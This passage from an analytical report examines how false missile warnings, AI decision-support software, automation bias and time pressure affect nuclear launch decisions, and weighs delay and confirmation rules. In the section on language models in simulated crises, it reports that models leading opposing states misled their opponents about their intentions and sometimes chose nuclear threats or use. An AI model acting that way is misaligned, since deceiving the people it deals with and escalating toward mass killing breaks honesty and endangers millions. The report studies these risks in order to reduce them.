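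Their model also suggests that a defender should commit to a response in advance, though this does not always mean retaliating more after every signal. A nuclear state could follow that advice by promising certain retaliation for a confirmed attack and none for sensor data alone. Disbelieving a real warning would then matter much less, because the first explosions would correct the error while the country could still respond, whereas a mistaken launch cannot be corrected. Disbelief would still do harm when steps depend on early warning, such as getting bombers into the air or moving the president.

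### Where the model breaks down

The timing of checks can matter more than the length of the decision window, because the chance of exposing a fake varies from minute to minute. Officers may learn little until a particular check becomes possible. In Wright and Fetter's timeline, radars detect an ordinary long-range missile about ten minutes after launch. If a fake appears only on infrared satellites, the missing radar track should start to expose it at that point. Moving the deadline from just after that check to just before it could leave nearly all such fakes unexposed, while losing the same amount of time later might change almost nothing.

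The best fakes might survive every check until the predicted impact time passes and nothing lands, so a few more minutes would not help expose them. If one fake in five were that good, 63 percent of all fakes would outlast a five-minute window and 43 percent a ten-minute one, instead of 54 and 29 percent.

The model overstates the danger of very short windows. With no time at all, no fake would be exposed in time, but the leader could not order a launch before the deadline either. A deceiver who wanted a mistaken launch would need a window long enough for an order but too short for a proper check. However, a government that feared having no window might authorize officers in advance to launch, and then even the shortest window could be dangerous.

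The starting number of deliberate fakes is also very uncertain. If they are extremely rare, as the lack of any public case may suggest, even tripling their number might add less danger than a small increase in accidents.

The chance that a leader acts on a warning is even more uncertain. If leaders never launched on warning alone, that chance would be zero, and neither shorter windows nor more fabricated warnings could cause a mistaken launch on warning. Podvig's account of the Soviet system suggests that a nuclear state can come close to this by requiring confirmed explosions before it launches.

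Refusing to launch on warning would not remove every danger from fabricated signals. In several of the Modern War Institute's scenarios, a leader sees false evidence that an enemy is preparing to attack and strikes first, without any missile warning. The leader hurries out of fear that the enemy will act sooner, so a rule against launching on warning would not prevent the strike.

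## How AI advice and time pressure affect human judgement

A false warning usually has to get past several officers before it can mislead a leader, and in future it may have to get past AI software too. The software could help officers reject false warnings, but they could also accept its output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. Requiring a person to approve a decision, known as keeping a human in the loop, offers little protection if that person nearly always accepts the software's output.

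### What is in use and what is planned

American warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, but Agahi writes that they still rely on people to interpret the results. AI that would do more of the interpreting is mostly still in development.

| System | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automated detection and tracking | Find possible missile launches for officers to assess | In service |
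| Maven Smart System | Find and identify targets in conventional war | In service |
| Northrop Grumman's software for the Space Force | Reject false missile tracks | In development in 2024; current status unclear |
| Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Combine sensor data and intelligence to identify threats | The Pentagon sought proposals in September 2026 |

Armed forces want tools like Maven because fewer people can then do the same work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that an Army unit using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell that had more than 2,000. That also leaves far fewer people to notice a mistake.

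The newest plan is the Defense Innovation Unit's project to combine sensor data with intelligence. Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the software should display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. It should attach a confidence score to each alert and be able to run with an analyst taking part in each decision, with a person only supervising, or automatically.

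Peck describes the project mainly as help for missile defense crews, who must decide quickly when to fire scarce interceptors. Automation is easier to justify there, because wasting an interceptor does far less harm than mistakenly launching a nuclear missile. But the software would use the same kinds of data as nuclear warning systems, so its alerts could also reach the officers who assess an attack.

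*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes Chinese officials who worried more that their forces would miss a sudden attack than that they would raise a false alarm. China was investing heavily in AI decision support, partly to detect such an attack sooner. Software built with that priority would probably have a lower threshold for reporting an attack and raise more false alarms.

Computer advice on nuclear war dates back to the Cold War, when Soviet leaders had the KGB develop VRYAN, a program meant to compare the two sides' strength and tell the leaders when they needed to strike first. A mistake by such a program could be harder to expose than a false missile warning, because the program doesn't predict an impact time, so people can't discover the error by seeing that time pass without an explosion.

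### Whether AI would make warnings more reliable

The best argument for AI is that it could remove many false alarms while removing few real warnings. Suppose software removes 90 percent of the sensor's false alarms in the earlier invented example, but also 1 percent of the real warnings. The chance that an alarm is real then rises from 1 to 9 percent on a calm day and from 91 to 99 percent in a crisis, but the system misses about 2 percent of attacks instead of 1 percent.

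Software could also cross-check data faster than people can. In November 1979, officers took six to eight minutes to find that the sensors had detected nothing. A program could have done this within seconds, and could have detected just as quickly that the command posts' displays disagreed in June 1980.

Those checks wouldn't need machine learning. Messmer distinguishes neural networks from rules-based systems, which follow fixed rules and always give the same answer for the same input. A rule that flags any displayed missile that has no matching sensor data would be easy to test and explain. Machine learning is more useful for problems that are hard to reduce to rules, such as telling a rocket plume from unusual sunlight.

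Developers of AI warning software can replay years of recorded data to see how often it would have raised a false alarm, but they can measure the share of attacks it would miss only in simulations. Messmer adds that there is little data from nuclear crises, and that software trained on other crises could misread a nuclear one.

AI also handles unfamiliar events poorly. Software trained on earlier launches from the Norwegian site would have seen nothing like the unusually large rocket of 1995. Political context could have helped, since Russia had little reason to expect an attack that day. Agahi warns that AI may be good at detecting a launch but lack the context to judge whether it is a threat.

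A confidence score could make a false launch warning more persuasive. In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) imagine an official who receives an AI estimate that a launch is 94 percent probable but can't reconstruct how the system reached it. They contrast this official with Petrov, who knew his satellites well enough to doubt their warning.

Even a well-tested score could mislead because it depends on the base rate of attack in the training data. If developers trained the software on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events, a score of 94 percent would mean the evidence is about 16 times as likely during an attack as without one. With the base rates in the earlier example, the actual chance of attack would be about 0.0016 percent on the calm day and 1.5 percent in the crisis. Officers would need to know what base rate the software assumes before they could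 use its score.

Having people in charge does not reliably prevent such errors. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft, killing three people, even with people in the loop. The system's automated tracking and identification had failed, but crews were also following an established practice of relying on its automated settings. Better judgment by individual officers would not fix that practice.

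### Experiments with AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested automation bias with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft with some of its features hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

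Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with a recommendation. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. People therefore seem to become more willing to follow AI as they gain some familiarity with it, then more careful as they gain more.

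In the harder rounds, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer in response to AI advice. These rounds varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time. Horowitz and Kahn did not set out to test that effect, because they considered earlier research on it well established.

Changing an answer was also not always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The study is therefore better evidence of who follows AI advice than of how often trained officers would follow it when it is wrong.

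In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. They analysed the effect of AI advice only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice.

| Result | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
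| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds analyzed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed AI advice when it was wrong, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds analyzed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted estimate in the third row is the most relevant to a false warning because it is the chance that a person will follow wrong AI advice. Cadets did so less than half as often as the public. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often for well-tested sources as for those still in testing, but whether the source was AI or human made little difference. Training may explain some of the difference between cadets and the public, but the cadets were also much better at the task in practice and took the test three years later.

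The last row is harder to trust. Kahn and colleagues interpret it as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice from a machine, and conclude that this is much more common than automation bias. They say they analyzed only rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But their 516 cadet rounds nearly match the number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 percent, or about 519). The count therefore probably includes rounds in which the cadet and the AI already agreed. If so, a cadet whose first answer was right and who kept it would count as having rejected correct advice.

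Algorithm aversion can still be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the USS Vincennes's combat system had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. Officers who have seen many false alarms might reject a correct AI warning, or a correct AI finding that an alarm is false.

The cadets resemble warning officers more than the public does, but the test may underestimate automation bias in a real warning center. The advice they received was wrong about half the time, while good warning software would nearly always be right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The cadets also had to answer before they saw the advice, whereas a warning officer might see the AI alert first. On the other hand, officers train for their particular job, work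 in teams and know that a mistake could kill millions of people.

The experiments also didn't test whether people fail to act when software gives no alert. That matters for software that rejects false tracks, because if it wrongly removed a real missile's track, officers might never see it.

Adding a second officer may help less than it seems to, because both officers see the same AI alert, and one that convinces the first will probably also convince the second. This is a common-cause failure, like a fault that affects both kinds of sensor. If each officer accepts a wrong alert 8 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both will accept it only 0.6 percent of the time. If their errors are linked, the chance that both accept it could be much closer to 8 percent.

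AI advice can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI advice was wrong. Participants with AI available almost never declined, whether they had asked for the advice or saw it on the screen without asking. They were right about a third as often as participants without AI, but nearly twice as confident.

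Rewarding accuracy and penalizing mistakes led participants to consult and follow the AI less. They also declined to answer more often, though still far less often than people without AI. The AI in these experiments was right much less often than everyday AI is, but the experiments resemble a successful deception, in which the software has already classified the fake as real and its advice is wrong. In missile warning, the equivalent of "I don't know" is to report low confidence or recheck the data. If AI advice discouraged officers from doing so, they could turn an uncertain signal into a firm report before the evidence justified one.

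A workshop by the European Leadership Network, a think tank, came closer to the setting of a nuclear crisis. In *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision making*, Pogrebna and Paul describe a prototype simulation with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. Participants included military advisers, behavioral scientists and technology developers. A workshop like this can suggest which biases to study, but measuring how often they occur would take a controlled experiment with warning officers.

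### Launch decisions in virtual reality

Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt studied the launch decision in a virtual-reality simulation called The Nuclear Biscuit. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, they collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021. Each participant is sworn in as president, learns that missiles are coming, and has only minutes to decide whether to retaliate before the incoming missiles destroy the American missiles in silos.

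Most participants chose to escalate and "only very few decided not to respond", Kütt said in a December 2021 Guardian report, reposted by ISPR as *’15 minutes to save the world’*. Weiner said participants wished they knew more but felt "pressure to make a decision anyway". In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner, Riles said two-thirds of participants launched, and many did so even when warned of a possible false alarm.

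It isn't clear why Kütt's description sounds higher than two-thirds. He may have been describing early results, or participants may have had different options. The available options do seem to affect what people choose. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente write in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* that many people choose not to launch when that option is explicit, but most choose some form of retaliation when it is missing. They list an unpublished manuscript on this effect by Weiner, Slovic, Kütt and others. AI could have a similar influence if it drafted the president's options and left out waiting.

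In a Princeton SGS seminar summary, Weiner and Kütt conclude that the results cast doubt on the assumption that a president would respond rationally to an incoming strike. The results show that a warning about false alarms often isn't enough to stop people from launching. They alone don't show that the participants were irrational, since some may have believed that the attack was real and that the country had to retaliate. To measure the effect of time pressure, researchers would need a similar group with much longer to decide.

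The simulation is realistic in one important way, because Riles's page describes a decision time of seven or eight minutes, close to the seven in Blair's timeline. But the participants knew that nobody would die, and a real president might be more cautious or more frightened. The finding is therefore a reason to doubt that presidents would resist a convincing false alarm, but it can't be used to estimate the chance that a president would launch. Other researchers could study how participants weighed the possibility of a false alarm by using the transcripts of the simulations and follow-up interviews that Weiner and Kütt deposited for *Nuclear Biscuit* (2025).

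### Information overload and psychic numbing

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that AI could contribute to a nuclear war even if it never controlled a weapon or recommended a strike. They think AI could overwhelm leaders with information and worsen existing weaknesses in human judgment. Slovic and Lin (2020) had already warned that fast, intuitive reactions may be the worst way to decide on using nuclear weapons.

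The overload argument is that warnings, images and reports can now arrive faster than people can absorb them. Some will be false, and even accurate ones can mislead without context. In an example from Slovic and Lin, an AI system correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving. A worried official interprets the movement as possible preparations for an attack, and a better detector would not correct that interpretation.

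The Defense Innovation Unit is planning software that would normally handle 20 to 30 megabytes of data a minute but could cope with bursts of up to five gigabytes, about 200 times as much as in a typical minute. Officers can't expand their own capacity like that in a crisis. Good software could reduce their burden by showing them only what matters, but they would then depend more on its selection and have less chance to notice what it left out.

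Slovic and Lin's other concern is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings do not keep pace with the number of people who suffer. They describe a survey experiment that asked nearly 3,000 American adults about a hypothetical ground war with Iran. The United States could win the ground war, but a nuclear strike on a city would end it sooner and spare American troops. Some participants considered a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and others considered one that would kill two million. Support was 31.6 percent for the smaller strike and 27.6 percent for the larger one, although the larger strike would kill 20 times as many people.

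When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using either rose to 40 percent, most of it for the smaller one. The comparison made people notice the difference in deaths and also made killing 100,000 people look more acceptable.

The experiment involved no missile warning and did not test the effect of AI or information overload. Participants were deciding whether to use nuclear weapons first, whereas a president who receives a warning would think the other side had already fired. The study therefore supports the argument about numbing much better than the argument about overload.

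Numbing could still affect a decision to launch on warning. Under the earlier decision rule, the odds of attack must exceed the harm from a mistaken launch divided by the harm from waiting. Suppose the true ratio is 100, but numbing makes a mistaken launch feel only one-twentieth as bad, while the losses from waiting feel immediate. The leader would then act as if the ratio were five. A single alarm in the earlier crisis example gives odds of 9.9 to 1, which would seem to justify a launch but fall far short of the true threshold of 100. More accurate sensors would improve the estimate of the chance of attack, but they would not correct this misjudgement of the consequences.

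### Language models in simulated crises

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Language models could still influence those decisions by drafting assessments and options. Researchers have begun to test how the models behave when advising or playing national leaders.

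In *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Payne simulated a crisis in which AI models led opposing states over many turns. Nazir and Imtiaz report that the models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and that all three misled their opponents about their intentions. Under pressure, the models sometimes reduced the violence but never made concessions or withdrew.

Nazir and Imtiaz conclude that AI systems do not observe the taboo against using nuclear weapons. The simulation gives weaker support for this than they suggest, because its design encouraged escalation. In one scenario, the instructions told the model that its government faced destruction and that "all options must be considered". *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the simulation also included random accidents once a crisis reached the nuclear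 level. These accidents could make an action more aggressive than the model had chosen, but never less.

Jensen and colleagues found more restraint with a simpler test. They asked eight models to choose among set responses in 76 escalation scenarios, varying which country the model advised. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. Their makers have since released newer models, which may behave differently. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never did. Threats were much more common, and the share of answers involving either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM.

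The answers also depended on details an official might not notice. On average, the models gave nuclear answers 31 percent of the time when they advised North Korea and about 10 percent of the time when they advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy. The share of nuclear answers rose by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four each for GPT and GLM when the prompt included extra sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike. A false report that made a crisis seem to threaten the state's survival could have a similar effect on a model's advice.

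Neither study measured how well a model can tell a real missile warning from a false one. Jensen and colleagues also gave the models no option to ask for more information, which would often be the best response to an uncertain alarm. Their study had no human answers for comparison, so its results can't show whether the models are more or less aggressive than officials would be.

The models often gave inconsistent answers, which is the most relevant finding for officers with little time. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, randomly reordering the choices, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something less drastic in others. An officer who asked several times could treat such disagreement as a sign that the advice was unreliable. An officer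 with only a few minutes to decide might ask once and not discover the inconsistency.

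## Delays built into human decisions

A government worried about false warnings could require its officers and leaders to take longer to decide. Most nuclear-armed states have instead promised to keep a human in the loop, which does not necessarily slow their decisions.

### Why a human in the loop can still be fast

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes the US Defense Department's 2012 definition of "in the loop", which covers weapons that need a human operator to select and authorize specific targets. A person "on the loop" can stop an automated action, but the system does not wait for permission. For nuclear weapons, keeping a human in the loop means that nothing launches until a person approves. A leader who approves a launch with only two minutes and one screen to go on still meets that condition.

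Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, quotes the physicist Richard Garwin as writing that the American warning system leaves the decision maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors". By the time a warning reaches the president, officers and computers have reduced the data to a short assessment. This protects the president from information overload, but it also removes most of the information needed to question the assessment.

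In the earlier model of how long officers take to expose a fake, 78 percent of fakes would still be unexposed after two minutes. In *War on the Rocks*, Depp and Scharre use Petrov's case to show what human judgment can add, but warn that merely having humans in the loop will not be enough. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) also calls keeping humans in the loop necessary but insufficient, partly because he expects AI-enabled warfare to leave less time for judgment.

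### What governments have promised

The main commitments differ in what they require people to control.

| Commitment | Form | What people must control or take part in |
|---|---|---|
| US, UK and France, August 2022 | Joint working paper | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Written policy | The same actions, for the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
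| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Summit statement, later quoted in a UN resolution | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| US defense act for fiscal year 2025, section 1638 | Law | Carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | General Assembly resolution | Nuclear command, control and communications systems |
| US report to a nuclear treaty conference, May 2026 | Written policy | Informing and executing the president's decisions, "in all cases" |
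| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Spoken account by a US official | Military decisions that use advanced AI |

None of these commitments sets a minimum time for a decision or a standard of evidence. The word "informing" comes closest, because it extends human involvement to the assessments a president receives. The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision, so a leader who approved a launch seconds after receiving evidence produced entirely by AI would still comply with the statement.

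The American law is also narrow. According to the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, the law makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names three safeguards: the way weapons function, the checks on messages from commanders, and the principle that people must act to carry out the president's decisions. It does not list the quality of the warning. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, states that the policy allows AI in early warning. The AGORA legislation database's entry, *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*, gives the section's title as "Sense of Congress", which suggests a statement of principle more than an enforceable ban.

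Congress may add to this. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported on new rules in July. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the next annual defense bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

Other governments have made looser promises. Britain pledged in 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its weapons at all times. China wrote in 2025 that humans must take "ultimate responsibility", and India said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control. Pakistan supports the principle and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. Russia told the 2026 treaty conference that human judgment plays "a decisive role", but opposes using the phrase "meaningful human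 control" in international agreements because the term has no clear legal definition. The Arms Control Association's list does not include Israel or North Korea.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is the only one of these texts that mentions shorter decision times. Its preamble warns of "shortened action and response windows" and of misleading AI outputs, but the paragraphs that ask states to act mention neither. Those paragraphs demand human control and oversight, and urge nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that AI will not start decisions on nuclear use by itself. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. The United Nations recorded a committee vote of 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against the resolution, although each has made a similar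 promise. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear weapons state opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

The most recent commitment is the least well documented. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as adding that superintelligence should not be "autonomous for major military actions". A nuclear launch would certainly be a major military action, but a person can be "involved" in a decision without having much control over it.

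Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. China's more general account called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

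### Four tests for a delay

A rule that delays a decision is useful only if it meets four conditions. The added time should bring new evidence. Enough weapons and someone able to order their use should survive the wait. The rule should hold in a crisis, when frightened people will want to drop it. And it should not make a first strike look more likely to succeed.

| Proposal | Brings new evidence? | Can forces survive it? | Holds in a crisis? | Avoids tempting an attacker? |
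|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required wait or confirmation | Yes, if it lasts until another check is possible | Yes for submarines, only partly for silo missiles | Doubtful if the president can cancel it | Yes, if enough forces survive |
| Second person who must agree | Only if that person has separate information | Yes, if someone can replace a missing person | Doubtful if people are hard to reach | Not if killing one person blocks a response |
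| Check by people who have not seen the AI's verdict | Yes, a separate judgment | Yes, if it runs alongside the AI | Doubtful if commanders are short of staff | Yes |
| AI adviser that looks for signs of a false alarm | Yes, if it is reliable | Yes, it could take seconds | Probably | Not if an attacker can fool it |
| Ban on AI advice | No | Yes | Doubtful, because it is hard to enforce | Yes |

### Waiting and confirmation rules

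In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair (2018) called for major changes to the launch procedure, partly so that nobody could rush a president into retaliating. Kimball wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation altogether. Phillips proposed the strictest waiting rule, a standing order against launching before a nuclear explosion.

A shorter wait should depend on a particular check rather than a fixed number of minutes. A better rule would forbid an order until radars have had time to detect the missiles. In the earlier crisis example, a missing radar track at that point cut the chance of attack from 91 to 9 percent. Radars detect an ordinary long-range missile about ten minutes after launch, which is also when the president starts to deliberate in Blair's timeline. A two-minute wait starting then would allow time for radar data to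 arrive and leave the president five of the original seven minutes. But if AI sped up the first assessment and the president started at minute 7, the same wait would end at minute 9, before the radars could detect anything.

The United States could follow even Phillips's rule and still retaliate if its command system survived, because enough submarines and silo missiles would remain. In an attack from nearby submarines, the president would have no time to save the silo missiles anyway. The greater danger is that the president would die before giving an order, so a waiting rule must provide for a successor who can act. Waiting would be much riskier for a country with few weapons that could survive a first strike.

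The rule would be hard to maintain in a crisis, because a president who sets it by order can cancel it the same way. A law would be harder to undo. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) explains that some people trace the president's sole authority to the constitutional role of commander in chief, but that it also reflects several statutes. Congress therefore has some basis for attaching conditions, though a president might dispute them, and no court could settle the dispute within minutes. The law would work mainly by changing the procedures that officers and presidents practice.

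If the waiting period were published, an attacker would also know how long the missiles would stay in their silos. This matters little if the attacker can't destroy the submarines in that time. The government could also keep the details secret.

### A second person who must agree

A US president can order a launch without consulting anyone, and nobody in the Defense Department, Congress or the courts can lawfully stop the order, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017). The group considers some other countries' chains of command distinctly less risky. Yet Wellerstein (2020) writes that authority appears to rest with a single leader in almost every nuclear-armed state. Both could be right if some leaders hold formal authority but need other people's help to use it. Podvig believes this was true of the Soviet leader.

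A two-person rule gives someone else the chance to disagree, unlike two-action release, which lets one operator press a button twice. Two-thirds of the participants in The Nuclear Biscuit launched. If two people were each that likely to launch and decided independently, both would agree to launch 44 percent of the time, so the rule would prevent only a third of the launches. It would probably prevent fewer in practice, because both people would hear the same briefing. A second person with a separate line to the sensor crews would be a much better safeguard.

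Finding the second person also takes time, and according to Blair, some advisers have failed to join the call in time. If retaliation required that person's agreement, an attacker could block it by killing either of the two people. A list of substitutes would reduce that danger, but each substitute would need secure communications and regular practice.

The rule makes the most sense when the United States would be the first to use nuclear weapons, another danger that Blair wanted to address. In that case, no incoming missile limits the time to decide, so waiting for a second opinion does little harm. The rule could also stop a leader who wants to strike first because of a fabricated report that an enemy is preparing to attack.

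### People who have not seen the AI's verdict

Officers could avoid automation bias by judging the sensor data before they learn what the software concluded. The closest published proposal, in Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (Arms Control Association, 2024), is to separate early-warning systems from the systems that authorize nuclear use and require a human to carry information from one to the other. This "firebreak" would stop a software error from passing directly into a launch system, but the person would still read the warning system's output and might accept it without question.

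Hiding the AI's verdict from the officers would make their judgment more independent, so a wrong alert would be less likely to mislead all of them at once. This would help less if the sensor data were false, because the same data could mislead both the AI and the officers. The officers should therefore get their data by a separate route.

This check need not take longer than the present system. In Blair's timeline, the warning teams already spend about three minutes on their first assessment, and the AI could run alongside them. The country would give up the three minutes that AI might save and would have to keep the analysts that AI might have replaced. Commanders would also need to decide in advance what to do when the analysts and the AI disagree. Treating the alarm as unconfirmed would be safer than acting on whichever answer comes first, but it would slightly raise the chance of missing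 a real attack.

### An AI adviser that argues for a false alarm

Sankaran proposes an AI adviser that would look for evidence that an alert is false and argue the point to frightened decision makers. He suggests training it on past false alerts and warning-system failures, and having it check an alert from several perspectives, not just the technical one.

His examples are Petrov and Leonard Perroots, an American general. During a NATO exercise in 1983, parts of the Soviet armed forces moved to an unusual level of alert, and Perroots recommended against raising American readiness in response. A presidential advisory board later called this "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision". No American sensor had reported a missile attack, so the case supports restraint in a crisis more than it shows how well software could judge a missile warning.

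Past false alarms would also make a poor training set. The serious ones on public record are few and had very different causes, so the next may not resemble any of them. Simple fixed checks might be more reliable than anything the software learned from so few cases.

An adviser that looks only for signs of a false alarm can still make a launch more likely. Suppose it finds such signs in 90 percent of false alarms but also in 20 percent of real attacks. In the earlier crisis example, finding a sign would lower the estimated chance of an attack from 91 to 69 percent, while finding none would raise it to 99 percent. A deceiver who had learned to avoid the signs could therefore make a fake warning more convincing, because the adviser would find none. An attacker could also plant such signs in a real attack to make it look like a false alarm.

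The adviser would be most useful if it pointed officers to something they could check, such as a missing radar track. A general argument for doubt would be much less useful, because software built to argue one side could produce one every time.

### A ban on AI advice

Klare and Liang come close to proposing a ban. They want the United States to modernize its nuclear command system without adding "extraneous new software functions", and they think it is too early to rely on AI even to find patterns in early-warning data. They worry that if developers trained software on thousands of simulated surprise attacks, it would mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear one.

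A full ban on AI would remove one source of bad advice, but it would add no evidence and might remove some, for example by ruling out software that rejects false alarms. A narrower ban could allow AI to help detect missiles but not to recommend a response or draft the president's options. Kimball is particularly concerned about algorithms drafting those options. The narrower ban would keep most of the possible benefit, though AI-assisted detection could still mislead officers.

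Either ban would be hard to enforce, because officials may not know that AI helped write a report, as with the false report about the Chinese ship. Kimball suggests regular reports on how militaries use AI in nuclear operations, and independent audits. These could reveal which tools are in use while there is still time to remove them before a crisis.

### The case for automating the response

Supporters of automation also start from the shrinking decision window, but they oppose adding delays. They argue that if a surprise attack could kill the country's leaders before they responded, slower decisions would make such an attack more tempting, while a guaranteed response would make it pointless. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) quote Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the United States may need an "automated strategic response system based on artificial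 intelligence".

A guaranteed response could even give leaders more time, because a president who knew the country would retaliate after his or her death would have less reason to act on an uncertain warning. The Soviet Perimeter system offered some of this assurance, but its crew had to confirm nuclear explosions before launching. The argument therefore supports a response that can survive an attack, not one that a computer launches on sensor data. A sturdier command system run by people could provide the same assurance.

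Another argument for automation is that it makes threats easier to believe. A leader who threatens a nuclear attack may be bluffing, because carrying out the threat could destroy their own country. That risk would not stop a computer unless someone programmed it to weigh the consequences. Similarly, in the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses, so a driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel.

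In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this idea in three experiments in Britain. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version Putin keeps control of the launch, and in the other AI will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Members of the public saw one version, while members of Parliament (MPs) saw both in random order. The second experiment used milder wording that omitted the statement that a computer would make the final decision.

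| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Expected chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No clear change |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No clear change | About 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear change |

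The nine-percentage-point shift represents only ten or eleven MPs. The MPs were less willing to defy Putin in the automated version, even though they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain how a machine would behave, or thought that automation would make backing down easier to justify to voters.

A leader can also make a threat more effective without automating it. The 2025 version of the study included a vaguer threat that did not mention nuclear weapons. On a seven-point scale, MPs' opposition to defying Putin rose by 0.39 points when the threat became explicitly nuclear, and by another 0.18 when it was also automatic. In a simple count of supporters, however, automation accounted for most of the change.

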